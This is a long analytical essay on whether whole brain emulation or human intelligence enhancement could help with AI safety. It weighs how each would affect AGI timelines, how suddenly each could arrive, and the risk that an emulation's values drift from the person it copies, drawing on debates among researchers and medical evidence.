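РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* reports that Reardon has recruited more than 20 specialists to look for the basic algorithms of natural intelligence. They are focusing on cortical columns, small units of circuitry that repeat across the cortex. The company is buying electron microscopes to study cells at very fine scales and plans to transfer the mathematical principles it finds to silicon chips. It expects a full counterpart of the human brain to take seven to ten years, but wants to sell products much sooner. One would let an AI model learn while in use, through a memory system modelled on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories. Flourish is also negotiating with a large chipmaker to put its algorithms into phone processors.

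РБК-Україна also reports that recent work found the fruit fly's neural network to be ten times as efficient as the transformer, the design behind most language models. It does not explain what kind of efficiency was measured or how. Such claims from a young company deserve caution.

Flourish makes the takeover step more believable, although it is not trying to emulate anyone and so is not an example of an emulation project whose results leaked. Benson-Tilsen could previously only suppose that someone would want partial brain models, and now a company has half a billion dollars to spend on finding or buying them. He says a second group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding. Flourish hopes to sell a system that keeps learning, which most brain models still can't do. If an emulation project worked out the update rules, it would have solved the part of the problem with the most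 obvious commercial value.

The existence of Flourish could also weaken the case against emulation, because an emulation project adds less to the danger if AI companies are going to find the brain's algorithms anyway. Benson-Tilsen accepts a version of this argument. If Flourish or a similar group had discovered the dangerous algorithms but not yet turned them into a powerful AI, he thinks it might be worth racing to add a human connectome and finish an emulation first. Otherwise he rejects the excuse that others are already doing it, because a talented and determined team might still discover something that nobody else would have.

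### Byrnes on connectomes

Byrnes, the commenter mentioned earlier, shares Benson-Tilsen's suspicion of emulation projects but makes an exception for mapping the connectome. He argued for mapping it in a 2023 post and defended that view in the comments on Benson-Tilsen's essay.

He divides the brain roughly into two parts. The cortex runs a large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, and he too fears what would happen if AI developers worked it out. The other part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, includes the hypothalamus and contains the logic of innate human drives. It consists of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons with odd, specific jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. These circuits are part of why people can be kind, and someone who understood them might be able to build an AI with a kind disposition.

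Laboratories now describe about ten of these groups in detail each year. At that rate, describing them all would take centuries. A connectome would show researchers which groups to study first, but they would still need to do the detailed studies.

Byrnes then argues that a connectome would give AI developers little they don't already have. Neuroscientists have studied small patches of cortex for decades, and thousands of papers describe its circuits. The MICrONS data are already available, and other groups have catalogued the genes active in each type of cell in the mouse cortex. Someone with a small grant has probably already measured whatever a whole-brain map could reveal about a cortical column. A map also records the brain at only one moment. In principle it could show what an animal knows, but not how the animal works out something new, and language models are already very good at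 using existing knowledge.

This might favour safety because AI developers do not need to know how human drives work to build AGI. Byrnes divides the design of a learning agent into the problems of what it tries to achieve and how it becomes good at achieving it. Developers can reach AGI by working almost entirely on the second problem, and he says nearly everyone in the field works this way. Knowledge of human drives bears on the first problem, so it can help with safety without bringing AGI much closer.

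Benson-Tilsen is unsure about connectomes and says he believes a little of this. His first main objection is that a project to map the whole brain would also map the cortex, and a published map would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build. His second is that he distrusts this type of argument. He says many researchers have promised a lot of safety for a little acceleration, the results were bad, and their funders could not tell which promises to believe. He compares this to a used car lot, where there may well be a good car but the buyer has no way to find it.

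Byrnes replies that accelerating AGI should count heavily against a proposal but not automatically rule it out, and that somebody has to judge each proposal on its merits. The two disagree partly because they favor different strategies. Benson-Tilsen mainly wants to delay AGI and thinks treaties and social pressure could do so for quite a long time. Byrnes doubts that anyone can stop basic research everywhere, so he wants to prepare for AGI, and he counts a connectome as preparation.

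Byrnes has the stronger factual case about the cortex, because he can point to existing measurements, whereas Benson-Tilsen says only that a full map might add something. The map's value for safety is more doubtful. A wiring diagram doesn't show which cells produce compassion, and Byrnes himself says that interpreting it would depend heavily on theory.

### The one-day estimate

Neither of them carefully estimates the acceleration. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) does, and concludes that investing $100 million in emulation research before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day.

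The calculation multiplies two fractions. Let *f* be the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, *I* the investment, *S* the world's yearly spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, and *T* the number of years until AGI. Neuroscience then accounts for *fT* years of progress, and the investment pays for *I*/(*ST*) of that neuroscience. So

acceleration (in years) = *fT* × *I*/(*ST*) = *fI*/*S*

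and the date of AGI cancels out.

To estimate *f*, the memo sorts twenty major innovations in deep learning by how strongly neuroscience influenced them. It finds a strong influence on two (the idea of a neural network and the convolutional network, a design for processing images), a weak influence on five, and none on the other thirteen, which include the transformer. Neuroscience's contribution comes to 20% on a generous count of the whole history, about 5% over the last fifteen years, and almost nothing over the last five. Spending also suggests a low figure. Neuroscience receives at most about 2% of the combined research budget, and the AI industry would be badly misallocating its money if neuroscience contributed much more than that. The memo settles on an average of 3%, although its author considers zero the most likely value. For *S* it uses $1 billion to $2 billion a year.

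| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress (*f*) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Investment as a share of yearly spending (*I*/*S*) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Acceleration | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

(The memo labels the last row as days per year of timeline, but since *T* has cancelled, the figures must be totals.)

Some of the inputs are imprecise. The main text puts the world's funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year, but the calculation of *f* uses $2 billion to $4 billion for just the part that concerns computation. Substituting these figures for *S* moves the central answer to between a few hours and about two days, which changes nothing important. The memo also discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendix that contains the calculation.

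A more serious weakness is how the estimate uses history. It gives equal weight to each of twenty innovations, but one of the two that owe a strong debt to neuroscience is the neural network, on which nearly all the others depend. The estimate also treats a dollar of emulation research as equivalent to an average dollar of neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen argues that they are not equivalent, because ordinary neuroscience rarely tries to work out the brain's algorithms and an emulation project must.

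The memo allows for a sudden breakthrough, with a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea worth five years of progress. That averages one year per decade, or 10%, which supports the high case. But the memo still credits the investment with a share of that breakthrough based only on its share of the spending. If a well-aimed $100 million project had a 1% chance of bringing AGI forward by five years, the expected acceleration would be 18 days, though nobody knows whether 1% is too high or too low.

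The estimate also depends on the amount spent. Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars. With $10 billion in the formula, which is meant for small additions, the central case becomes about eleven weeks and the high case a year. The one-day figure is therefore decent evidence that a modest grant for brain mapping would do little harm, but poor evidence about a serious attempt to emulate a person. The memo's author thinks the grant would also do very little good, so the memo is not an argument for making it.

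### By-products of genetics and implants

Research on germline engineering produces knowledge that is harder to apply to AI. A polygenic score can predict a trait even if nobody knows what most of its variants do. To use the score, an AI developer would have to find out how each variant alters the developing brain, how the altered brain computes, and how to write that as a program. Methods of editing DNA or setting a cell's epigenomic state also have no obvious use in training neural networks.

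Adult gene editing would draw on the same knowledge. Research on signalling molecules would come a little closer to what AI developers want, because researchers would be studying what controls the update rules. But finding a signal would still be much easier than explaining how cells respond to it. A doctor could use a hormone that restored an adult's childhood capacity to learn without an equation for learning.

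Brain interfaces overlap with emulation far more. Interface designers and brain modellers both want to record more neurons, more precisely and for longer. In the discussion of the 2026 essay, one reader expected the first partial emulations to come from training large networks on recordings of living brains, and pointed to the company Merge, which is working on ultrasound methods that might one day distinguish single neurons. People also move between the fields, as Reardon did when he left brain interfaces at Meta for Flourish. Benson-Tilsen accepts that implants may require better access to the brain and that this could help AI developers. He would tolerate that risk for a good way to raise intelligence, but doesn't see how implants would provide one.

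An enhanced brain also gives AI developers less to copy than an emulation would. Nobody can save it to a file, isolate its cortex and run a thousand copies, or train it on a new task overnight. A laboratory could scan it after death, but would face the same difficulties as with any other brain. Benson-Tilsen describes the present situation as a kind of security through obscurity, because human brains contain powerful algorithms that nobody can read. Genetic methods could make those algorithms work better while leaving them unreadable, whereas an emulation project has to read at least some of them to succeed. This obscurity protects only the algorithms, since an enhanced person could still work for an AI company.

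## When each method could arrive, and how suddenly

Schons, writing in Asimov Press, thinks researchers could build the first emulation of a human brain by the late 2040s, though he calls this date optimistic and says it depends on earlier successes. Researchers would first have to emulate a brain of fewer than a million neurons, such as a larval zebrafish's or a fruit fly's, which he thinks could happen within three to eight years for about $100 million. A convincing emulation of a mouse brain would follow in the 2030s. He says the mouse could take ten years longer than this and the human 20 to 50 years longer, so the first human emulation might not arrive until the late 2090s. These dates are for a generic human brain, and a copy of a particular person's would take longer.

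Sandberg reached a similarly wide range in 2014 with a simple model. An emulation becomes possible when the last of three things is ready:

*T*(emulation) = the latest of *T*(computers), *T*(scanning) and *T*(neuroscience)

Sandberg drew the three dates at random from probability distributions 100,000 times. His estimates of how much detail an emulation needs, and how much computing power each level of detail requires, relied on the 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation that he had written with Bostrom. If emulation is possible, the model gives an even chance of it by 2064 and a 2.4% chance before 2040. Half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. When he used a different set of historical computer prices, the median date moved only to 2059, but the share of runs in which computers never became powerful enough rose from 20% to 51%. Sandberg warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses.

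*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and therefore well before any emulation. AI might speed up brain research, but Schons doubts that it would shorten the work much. The process has dozens of interdependent steps, and most of them involve handling tissue at a pace set by chemistry. The memo broadly agrees, but concedes that emulation would arrive sooner if it received hundreds of billions of dollars, as AI now does.

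### Emulation after AGI

Even if a superhuman AI existed tomorrow, a human emulation would probably take about another year, according to the memo. The AI could trace neurons, design experiments and write software with almost no effort, but it would still have to wait for cells and tissue.

| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the update rules | 3 to 12 months | Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature, and researchers would need two to four batches |
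| Testing on mice | 2 to 4 months | They must scan and emulate at least one mouse and compare its behaviour, and each correction adds weeks or months |
| Scanning a person | 2 to 4 months | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks however many machines there are |

The steps have to be done in order, because an emulated mouse is a poor test until the update rules are roughly right, and nobody should destroy a person's brain before the method works on mice. The ranges add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo estimates that the total would be roughly six months if almost everything works the first time, and that it could easily exceed twelve. A cautious team might also test the method on monkeys after mice and before a person.

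These times also assume far more microscopes than exist. According to the memo's calculations, scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and a faster scan would need proportionally more. A scan in two to four months would therefore need 48,000 to 96,000, although factories could build them while other teams worked on the update rules.

A superintelligent AI might find a shortcut to brain emulation. The memo argues against this from the amount of information in a brain. Describing each of the roughly 170 trillion synapses takes on the order of 100 bits, or about two petabytes in total, spread through 1.2 litres of tissue. Much of this information comes from one person's experience, so nobody could work it out from the genome or from other people's brains. No current method can read that much detail from a living brain. This is a good reason to expect scanning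 to stay slow and destructive, but it isn't proof, and the memo acknowledges that it didn't involve a thorough search for more exotic methods. Better molecular simulations could also replace most of the experiments on cultured neurons. That would shorten the longest wait in the table, though researchers would probably still need to grow at least one batch of neurons to check the simulated rules.

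Even in a year, AI would keep improving unless somebody stopped it. The memo concludes that emulations could affect the arrival of advanced AI only if the world had agreed to halt AI development.

### Waiting for children, and for better adult methods

Germline engineering has a delay that money can't remove, because the children have to grow up. A child from an embryo chosen this year will be born in 2027 and will be 15 to 25 years old between 2042 and 2052. Embryo selection needs no further invention, but its effects are modest. Stronger forms of germline engineering still need a reliable way to set a cell's epigenomic state. Benson-Tilsen thinks this work is fairly close to feasible but gives no date. If it took ten years, the first children would reach the same ages between about 2052 and 2062, close to Schons's optimistic date for an emulation or a little after it.

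Some people who expect AGI soon prefer adult methods because these don't require waiting for a child to grow up. Benson-Tilsen would prefer them too if he thought they would be quicker, but he expects them to take decades without funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Geneticists can already compare the genes and abilities of huge numbers of living people, whereas a researcher who tries a new treatment on an adult volunteer waits a year to learn about one person. The volunteer may also score higher on the second intelligence test because of practice. Researchers can use animals to check whether a treatment is safe, but they can't learn much about human thought from tests of animal intelligence.

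Adult gene editing would require a long series of slow experiments on brains that have lost much of their childhood flexibility. Implants would have to go from fewer than ten thousand connections to a million, more than a hundredfold increase, and Benson-Tilsen thinks each tenfold increase could take several years of research. Surgeons would then still have to learn which connections improve thinking. He may be too pessimistic about methods he doesn't work on, but nobody has demonstrated an effect in healthy adults that could be used to make a better estimate.

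How much these delays matter depends on when AGI comes, and forecasts differ widely. Benson-Tilsen disputes the kind of confidence the memo's author has. He is not convinced by any case he has seen for putting the chance of AGI within 15 years above 80%, because he thinks current systems got most of their abilities by imitating what people had already worked out. Others conclude from these systems' rapid progress that AGI needs little more.

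To show what is at stake, he assumes AGI has the same chance of arriving each year. If that chance is 5%, AGI is as likely as not to arrive within 14 years, and at 10%, which he considers extremely aggressive, that time falls to under seven years. The table extends his two examples.

| Years from now | Chance AGI has not arrived, at 5% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 35% |
| 15 | 46% | 21% |
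| 20 | 36% | 12% |
| 25 | 28% | 7% |
| 35 | 17% | 3% |

If the second column is right, a child conceived today has a reasonable chance of growing up before AGI, and a child conceived in ten years has perhaps a 20–25% chance. If the third column is right, both are very likely to be too late, and so is an emulation built on Schons's schedule.

### Which part of emulation comes last

Emulation might arrive late but suddenly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that the order in which scanning, modelling and hardware mature affects how much warning people get.

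If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers would already be able to scan brains and turn the scans into working models, but computers could run only the models of small animals. People would see an emulated fly, then a mouse, and could estimate when a human would follow. The first human emulations would be slow, few and expensive. In Sandberg's model, each would cost at least a million dollars and possibly as much as a billion.

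If scanning comes last, the computers will already exist, so as soon as one scan succeeds, its owners can run many copies, or run some copies very fast. Because scans would be scarce and copies would cost less, a large population of emulations might descend from a handful of people.

Neuroscience could also be the final obstacle. Sandberg thinks a breakthrough might then come after so many years without visible progress that most people had stopped watching the field. In his model, when scanning or neuroscience arrives last, a million dollars most often buys fewer than a thousand emulations. In some runs it buys billions, though he is unsure how seriously to take those runs.

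Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56% of his 2014 runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The memo's figures suggest that computing power is now less likely to be last. The memo estimates that a fairly detailed emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, to run at normal speed, and that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Those chips could run 2,000 emulations, or 20 if only 1% of them were used for emulation. If that level of detail is enough, computing power is no longer the last requirement, and each further year of chip production makes the arrival of emulations more abrupt, because more of them could run as soon as the other requirements are met. If emulations must track the chemistry inside each cell, computing power could still be last.

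A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, suggests that emulation might be an exception to the usual smooth progress of technology because it is like stealing. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked room nearby, people could get steadily better at picking locks for years without having any nanotechnology, and then have all of it at once.

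This seems to contradict Benson-Tilsen's expectation that results will come piece by piece, but both could be right. AI developers might learn useful things from partial models for years before anyone has an emulation that can hold a job. Partial results would then give the public some warning, if their owners published them.

### Hanson and Shulman on the speed of change

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman argued online about how fast the world would change after the first emulation. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their exchange.

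Hanson expected a competitive race. Once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their failures. Eventually one group would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, but he couldn't see how that group could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. It would then cut costs, mostly through thousands of small improvements, and begin selling emulated labour when that became cheaper than human wages. Knowledge would leak, competitors would copy the leader, and the leader would become extremely rich without taking over the world.

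He didn't think the change would be slow. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he estimated that if past changes in economic growth are a guide, the next one could speed growth up by 60 to 250 times. He wrote that the world economy, which doubles in about 15 years, would then double in a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by those factors actually gives about three weeks to three months.)

Shulman thought one project could pull far ahead. His argument starts when an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire. From then on, the project can turn computers directly into researchers who improve emulations. He wrote *s* for the project's knowledge, *h* for its hardware, and *e* for the number of researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

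d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

More knowledge makes emulations more efficient, so the same hardware runs more researchers, who add knowledge faster. If efficiency barely rises with knowledge, progress slows down. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as often. If efficiency rises more steeply than that, knowledge grows explosively. A government could also multiply its project's hardware overnight by giving it a large share of the nation's server farms. If a thousand human engineers had been making good progress, a million emulated ones could in principle do a year of their work in about nine hours.

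Hanson replied that having the first cheap emulations doesn't make a firm better at finding the next improvement, since anyone with money can pay for research. James Miller, another contributor, added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman answered that only the leader would know how to turn money into cheap expert labour, and that selling the technology early would give away this advantage. He also thought no government that understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands.

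Hanson's argument about leaks is persuasive, since a single company has rarely kept an important technology to itself for long. But Shulman's argument requires only a short lead if growth is fast enough, and a year would be plenty. They disagree mainly about *e*(*s*), which nobody has measured.

The memo's estimates make Shulman's immediate jump look less likely with today's hardware. He imagined millions of copies running as soon as emulations became affordable, but all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000. Each emulation would also cost about 200 times as much per hour as a senior professional, so emulations wouldn't yet be affordable in the way his scenario requires. If better software lowered the cost to that of a senior professional, the same chips could run about 400,000. That would be a large research workforce, but it would need every AI chip in the world.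 A few more decades of chip production would make his numbers easier to reach.

Hanson's scenario also leaves out every other kind of machine intelligence, as he told his critics. If AGI comes first, AI would probably start the change that both men describe, and emulations would arrive in an economy that was already changing.

### Why enhanced people arrive gradually

A breakthrough in germline engineering would have none of these effects in its first decade. Even if companies announced a perfect method tomorrow, the only immediate result would be some pregnancies. Each child would need a clinic, parents who want the procedure and a normal upbringing. Ten years later, the oldest children would still be at school. Once they grew up, the effects would depend on what each of them chose to work on, and would appear over decades in universities and companies.

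Methods that work on adults would be quicker because the patients already have careers. But each implant or transplant would require an operation, and patients might need months or years to learn to use any new abilities. A signalling molecule could spread faster if it worked as an ordinary drug, since factories can make millions of doses. None of these methods would let a laboratory turn one success into a thousand researchers within a week.

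This difference in speed supports the view that emulation is the riskier method, though mainly if emulations come before powerful AI. Laws, markets and armed forces have more time to adjust to a change that takes thirty years than to a faster one.

### Bostrom's second transition

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) summarises Bostrom's reason for expecting a second dangerous transition if emulation comes first. The brain's structure limits what an emulation can become, but an AI designed from scratch has no such limit, so somebody will eventually build one. If people build designed AI first and survive, emulations add little further danger because something more powerful already exists.

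A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let *E* be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, *A* the chance that designed AI does so when ordinary humans build it, and *A*′ the same chance when emulations are there to help. Emulation first is the safer order only if

(1 − *E*)(1 − *A*′) > 1 − *A*

With invented values of 5% for *E* and 30% for *A*, emulations would be worth having first only if they reduced the risk from designed AI to below about 26%. The larger that risk is to begin with, the smaller the reduction needed to offset the risk from emulations.

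Eth thinks emulations could help make AI safe. People would probably choose to upload unusually able and ethical researchers, who could think much faster than anyone alive if they had enough hardware. If such a team couldn't build a safe AI, ordinary humans would be even less likely to manage it. He also expects *E* to be fairly small. The world already contains billions of human-level minds and none has taken over, and the brain's messy structure should keep an emulation from improving itself as fast as a designed AI could. He admits that in a very competitive economy, employers would select emulations for their profitability instead of their ethics, and firms racing to build AI might skip safeguards.

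His reply is weakest on timing. Fast researchers could speed up safety work, but they could also speed up work on building AI. Shulman asked Hanson whether a million emulations running a thousand times faster than humans would need more than a month to build a superhuman AI. If a month is enough, superhuman AI could follow emulation almost at once, and biological humans would have hardly any chance to intervene in between. For *A*′ to be lower than *A*, emulations would have to improve safety research more than they speed up everything else, or agree among themselves to wait.

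Enhanced humans would also live to see designed AI, so Bostrom's argument partly applies to them. But *E* differs, because their own arrival would be slow enough that it might hardly count as a dangerous transition.

### What hurrying emulation would be worth

Emulation will probably come after AGI, so the memo addresses the value of having it slightly sooner during a worldwide halt on further AI development. That value depends on *T*, the number of months needed to build an emulation; Δ, the number of months that earlier research would save; and *h*, the chance per month that the halt collapses.

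Saving time helps only if the halt breaks down during the time saved. If it lasts for many years, emulations arrive in time anyway, and if it collapses within weeks, they arrive too late anyway. The chance that the halt survives for *T* months and then fails within the next Δ months is approximately

*V* = *h*Δ*e*^(−*hT*)

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. (Strictly, the months that matter are the ones just before *T*, but for a small Δ the answer is almost the same.) This is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, which means that the halt lasts, on average, exactly as long as the work. Putting that value into the formula gives

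*V* = Δ/(*eT*)

With Δ = 0.3 months and *T* = 12 months, the result is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%, which is the best case. The same saving would be worth 0.4% if the average halt lasted five years and 0.2% if it lasted three months. The memo uses 0.3%.

The formula assumes that the halt is equally likely to fail in every month, and that emulations are decisive if they arrive before it fails but make no difference otherwise. It also assumes that the halt stops new AI but lets existing AI help with brain research, because without that help *T* would be far longer than a year.

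To value a $100 million investment, the memo's author multiplies the 0.3% by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance that politics would allow the halt, and a ten-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if everything worked. The investment then lowers the risk by about three in a million. These inputs are rough guesses, and a higher estimate of the chance of a halt would give a larger reduction.

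The result is small mainly because Δ is small. The memo's guess is that everything the field discovers in the next 20 years would save only about three months after AGI, since a powerful AI could quickly redo most of it. Saving three months would be worth about 9% at best, ten times as much as saving 0.3 months. So the estimate depends heavily on whether early work on the update rules would still be useful later, and Schons's proposed animal experiments might help answer that. Faster progress would also bring forward the partial results that AI developers could use, a drawback the formula leaves out.

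Benson-Tilsen makes almost the same argument for germline engineering, but over much longer periods. If enhanced people could make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, the gain is the chance that AGI would have arrived in those ten years. That is about five percentage points if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and about one point if it has a 10% chance. He assumes that AGI would otherwise be fatal and that enhanced people would solve the problem.

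Which method is faster therefore depends on when AI development is halted. If the halt came after AGI, a year or two might be long enough to develop an emulation, but not for a child to grow up. If governments stopped AI development before AGI, as Benson-Tilsen wants, there would be no superhuman AI to speed up the brain research. Emulation would then take decades, as in Schons's schedule, and children born in the 2030s could be adults before it was ready.

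## How copying a brain could change the person's values

An emulation that arrived in time would still be little help if it no longer shared the person's values. It might stay articulate and good at its work even if its motives had changed. Later attempts to make it cleverer bring other dangers, but its values could change before then, because the builders have to decide what to copy, what to guess and how the program should learn.

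### Why drives are harder to copy than reasoning

The brain's deeper regions are harder to model than the cortex because they are more varied. Byrnes cites a study in which researchers sequenced RNA, a sign of which genes a cell is using, from about four million neurons across the mouse brain and found a few thousand types of neuron. He thinks these types play quite different roles, so a good model of one type may not help much in modeling another.

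Builders can also test the cortex more easily than the parts of the brain that produce emotions, because they can give it a problem and check the answer. Nobody has a similar test for whether an emulation gets angry at the right times. A project that ran short of money would therefore tend to produce an emulation with good reasoning and crude emotions. One LessWrong commenter warned emulation researchers about this. People expect an upload to be kind because it contains whatever makes humans caring and wise, but that argument fails if the builders leave those parts out.

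The division between a reasoning cortex and a feeling core is only approximate. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, a post on LessWrong, discusses the puzzle of why certain neurons in the mouse's auditory cortex have receptors for oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth and attachment. One likely answer is that oxytocin makes a mother mouse more responsive to her pups' cries. If a modeller left the receptors out, an omission that an electron microscope would not reveal, the simulated mouse might hear the cries perfectly well but be less inclined to respond.

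Byrnes would like neuroscientists to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem thoroughly before they start on the cortex. An unfinished project would then have reproduced human drives without much intelligence, which is much less dangerous than intelligence without those drives. But commercial incentives favour working on the cortex, as Flourish's interest in cortical columns suggests.

### Filling the gaps by training

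When builders can't measure something about the brain, they can have a computer search for settings that make the whole program work. Benson-Tilsen thinks this step is the most likely to make an emulation unlike the person. Finding some learning rule that works is much easier than finding the one human neurons use, and the search stops at the first rule that is good enough.

Builders could ask the search for likeness as well as performance. It would then try to minimise something like

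total error = errors on tasks + *λ* × differences from the person's records

where *λ* sets how much likeness counts. The second term covers only what somebody recorded. A family might supply letters, videos and hours of conversation, and the search would favour programs that reproduced them. But two programs could match all those records and still behave differently when offered a great deal of power, if the person had never been in that position. Language models are a warning here, because developers trained them to imitate human writing and got good imitation without getting a human mechanism underneath.

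Recordings of the person's neurons would constrain the search more tightly, but they will be sparse, and the 2025 survey of the field predicts that modellers will extrapolate heavily from animals. Animal data may work for modelling a neuron's basic electrical behaviour, but they are less promising for modelling differences in character between people, such as loyalty or vanity.

Benson-Tilsen warned in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that "non-humane processes" would fill in many of an emulation's details. In a child, years of living among other people fill in many of these details. A trained substitute for part of the brain would lack that history, although the rest of the scanned brain would have it.

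The risk of changing a person's values depends on how much of the emulation has to be trained. The model of the fly's visual system described earlier came out realistic because the wiring map tightly limited what training could change. The same could be true of a human emulation with an excellent scan and only a few parameters left to fit. Benson-Tilsen's objection is strongest against a project that has to train the update rules, since a scan of dead tissue constrains those least.

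### Thirty seconds and thirty days

An emulation might be just like a human on a scale of 30 seconds but slowly turn into something more alien. This could happen if its builders copied the connections well but did not know how human neurons learn, so they trained a replacement that learns equally well.

For the first half-minute, almost everything the emulation does depends on connections that formed in the living brain. It recognises its sister, laughs at the family jokes and gives the person's opinions. After ten minutes, its understanding of the conversation depends partly on the new learning rule. After a few days, the rule has affected which events the emulation remembers and which it finds upsetting, and those memories influence how it reacts to the next event. It can still do the person's job, because the builders chose a rule that lets it learn well.

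A simple model shows how little a short conversation would reveal. Suppose an attachment to a friend has strength *a*, that contact renews it at a rate *r*, and that it fades at a rate *k*:

d*a*/d*t* = *r* − *ka*

The attachment settles at *r*/*k*, where renewal and fading balance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it fades by 1% a day in the person but by 2% a day in the emulation, because the trained rule is slightly different. If both see the friend equally often, the emulation's attachment would change as follows.

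| Time since the emulation started | Strength of the attachment, compared with the person's |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Over 99.999% |
| 1 day | 99% |
| 1 week | 93% |
| 1 month | 77% |
| 6 months | 51% |

This error levels off, leaving the emulation coherent and stable in character but with half the original attachment. Performance tests would give the builders no reason to prefer the slower fading, and faster fading might help with some tasks. An emulation running at five times human speed would experience the first month in six days.

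People's attachments weaken and their opinions change over the years, so an emulation that never changed would be a poor copy. Value drift is a departure from the way the person would have changed, which is hard to measure if scanning has destroyed the original brain.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts a similar pattern even without machine learning. If the update rules were slightly wrong, the emulation would probably be recognisable as the person but have altered learning, emotional regulation and personality, like someone after long exposure to a drug. The errors might also push it into states that no living brain can reach. The paper suggests that uploading someone might just produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane".

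A software engineer in an earlier online debate about emulation used drunkenness to make the opposite point. He suspected that small errors in the simulated physics would resemble small changes in temperature or body chemistry, and that an emulation as good as a slightly feverish and drunk person would still be impressive and useful. Both comparisons may hold for the first hour, but drunkenness wears off as the liver removes the alcohol, while an error in a program keeps affecting the emulation until somebody finds it. An emulation would also have to meet a much higher standard to be trusted with power than to be impressive.

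The cost of running an emulation adds another risk. The memo discusses training an ordinary neural network to imitate an emulation (distillation), because the network might be far cheaper to run. It tentatively suggests that this would work for the next few seconds of behaviour, but expresses much less confidence about how a person's beliefs and memories develop over months. To collect training data on that development, the builders might have to run the full emulation for years of its own experience. A company that wanted cheap workers might deliberately skip this step, which would produce the thirty-second copy again.

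### What happens to patients

These arguments assume that small physical changes can alter character without affecting competence. The most useful medical tests of this come from people with Parkinson's disease, which kills cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and reward. Dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine, help patients move but also affect the reward system. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, which doctors call impulse-control disorders.

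*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) studied 470 patients in Luxembourg. The researchers counted patients as having the disorder if they scored at least 1 on a single item of a standard rating scale. This was true of 6.9% of the 217 patients who did not take agonists and 15.4% of the 253 who did. If the drugs caused the whole difference, they caused the disorder in about one in twelve of the patients who took them. The researchers also followed 156 patients for two years and found that the disorder became more frequent among those on agonists.

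*Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* reports that 12.7% of 613 Parkinson's patients in the Spanish COPPADIS project had impulse-control disorders, compared with 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. The risk rose with the dose of dopamine agonists, which makes coincidence less likely. However, the study was observational, so doctors had chosen who received the drugs, and those patients may have differed in other ways. Affected patients were also more likely to have had an impulsive personality before the illness, which suggests that the drug often strengthened an existing tendency.

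It is uncertain how many Parkinson's patients have impulse control disorders. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies with rates from 2.6% to 34.8%, and some surveys fall outside that range. In *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder*, 42 of 90 patients in southern Brazil had symptoms on a short questionnaire. In *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016), a specialist in Shanghai interviewed everyone who seemed to have a disorder, and the study counted 9 cases among 217 patients. Questionnaires probably pick up much milder behaviour than specialists diagnose, although the patients and their treatment also differed.

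The effect of a dopamine agonist quite closely resembles that of one kind of modelling error. The drug acts on every cell that has the right receptors and pushes them all in the same direction, as a wrong value for that receptor would in an emulation. Some patients start to want things they did not want before, although they can still hold a conversation and, in some cases, do their jobs. Most people on these drugs show no such change, and those who do usually keep their other loyalties.

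The risk from one drug is low, but an emulation with many errors of this size would carry a higher risk. Suppose ten receptor types were each wrong by enough to cause an 8.5% chance of a noticeable change, which was the difference in the Luxembourg study. If the effects were independent, the chance of at least one change would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. This is only an illustration, because real errors might partly cancel out or make each other worse.

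Deep brain stimulation is another test, because surgeons change the activity of a small region and can then switch the change off. They use it to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's, and some patients become apathetic, impulsive or elated. In a well-known Dutch case, a stimulator relieved a 62-year-old man's severe disability but made him manic, and his doctors could not find a setting that relieved the disability without causing mania. They judged him able to make the decision when the stimulator was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Ethicists who reviewed this literature have complained that writers repeatedly cite a handful of striking cases, while few studies measure personality before and after surgery. The cases prove that such changes can happen, but they are not a sound basis for estimating how often.

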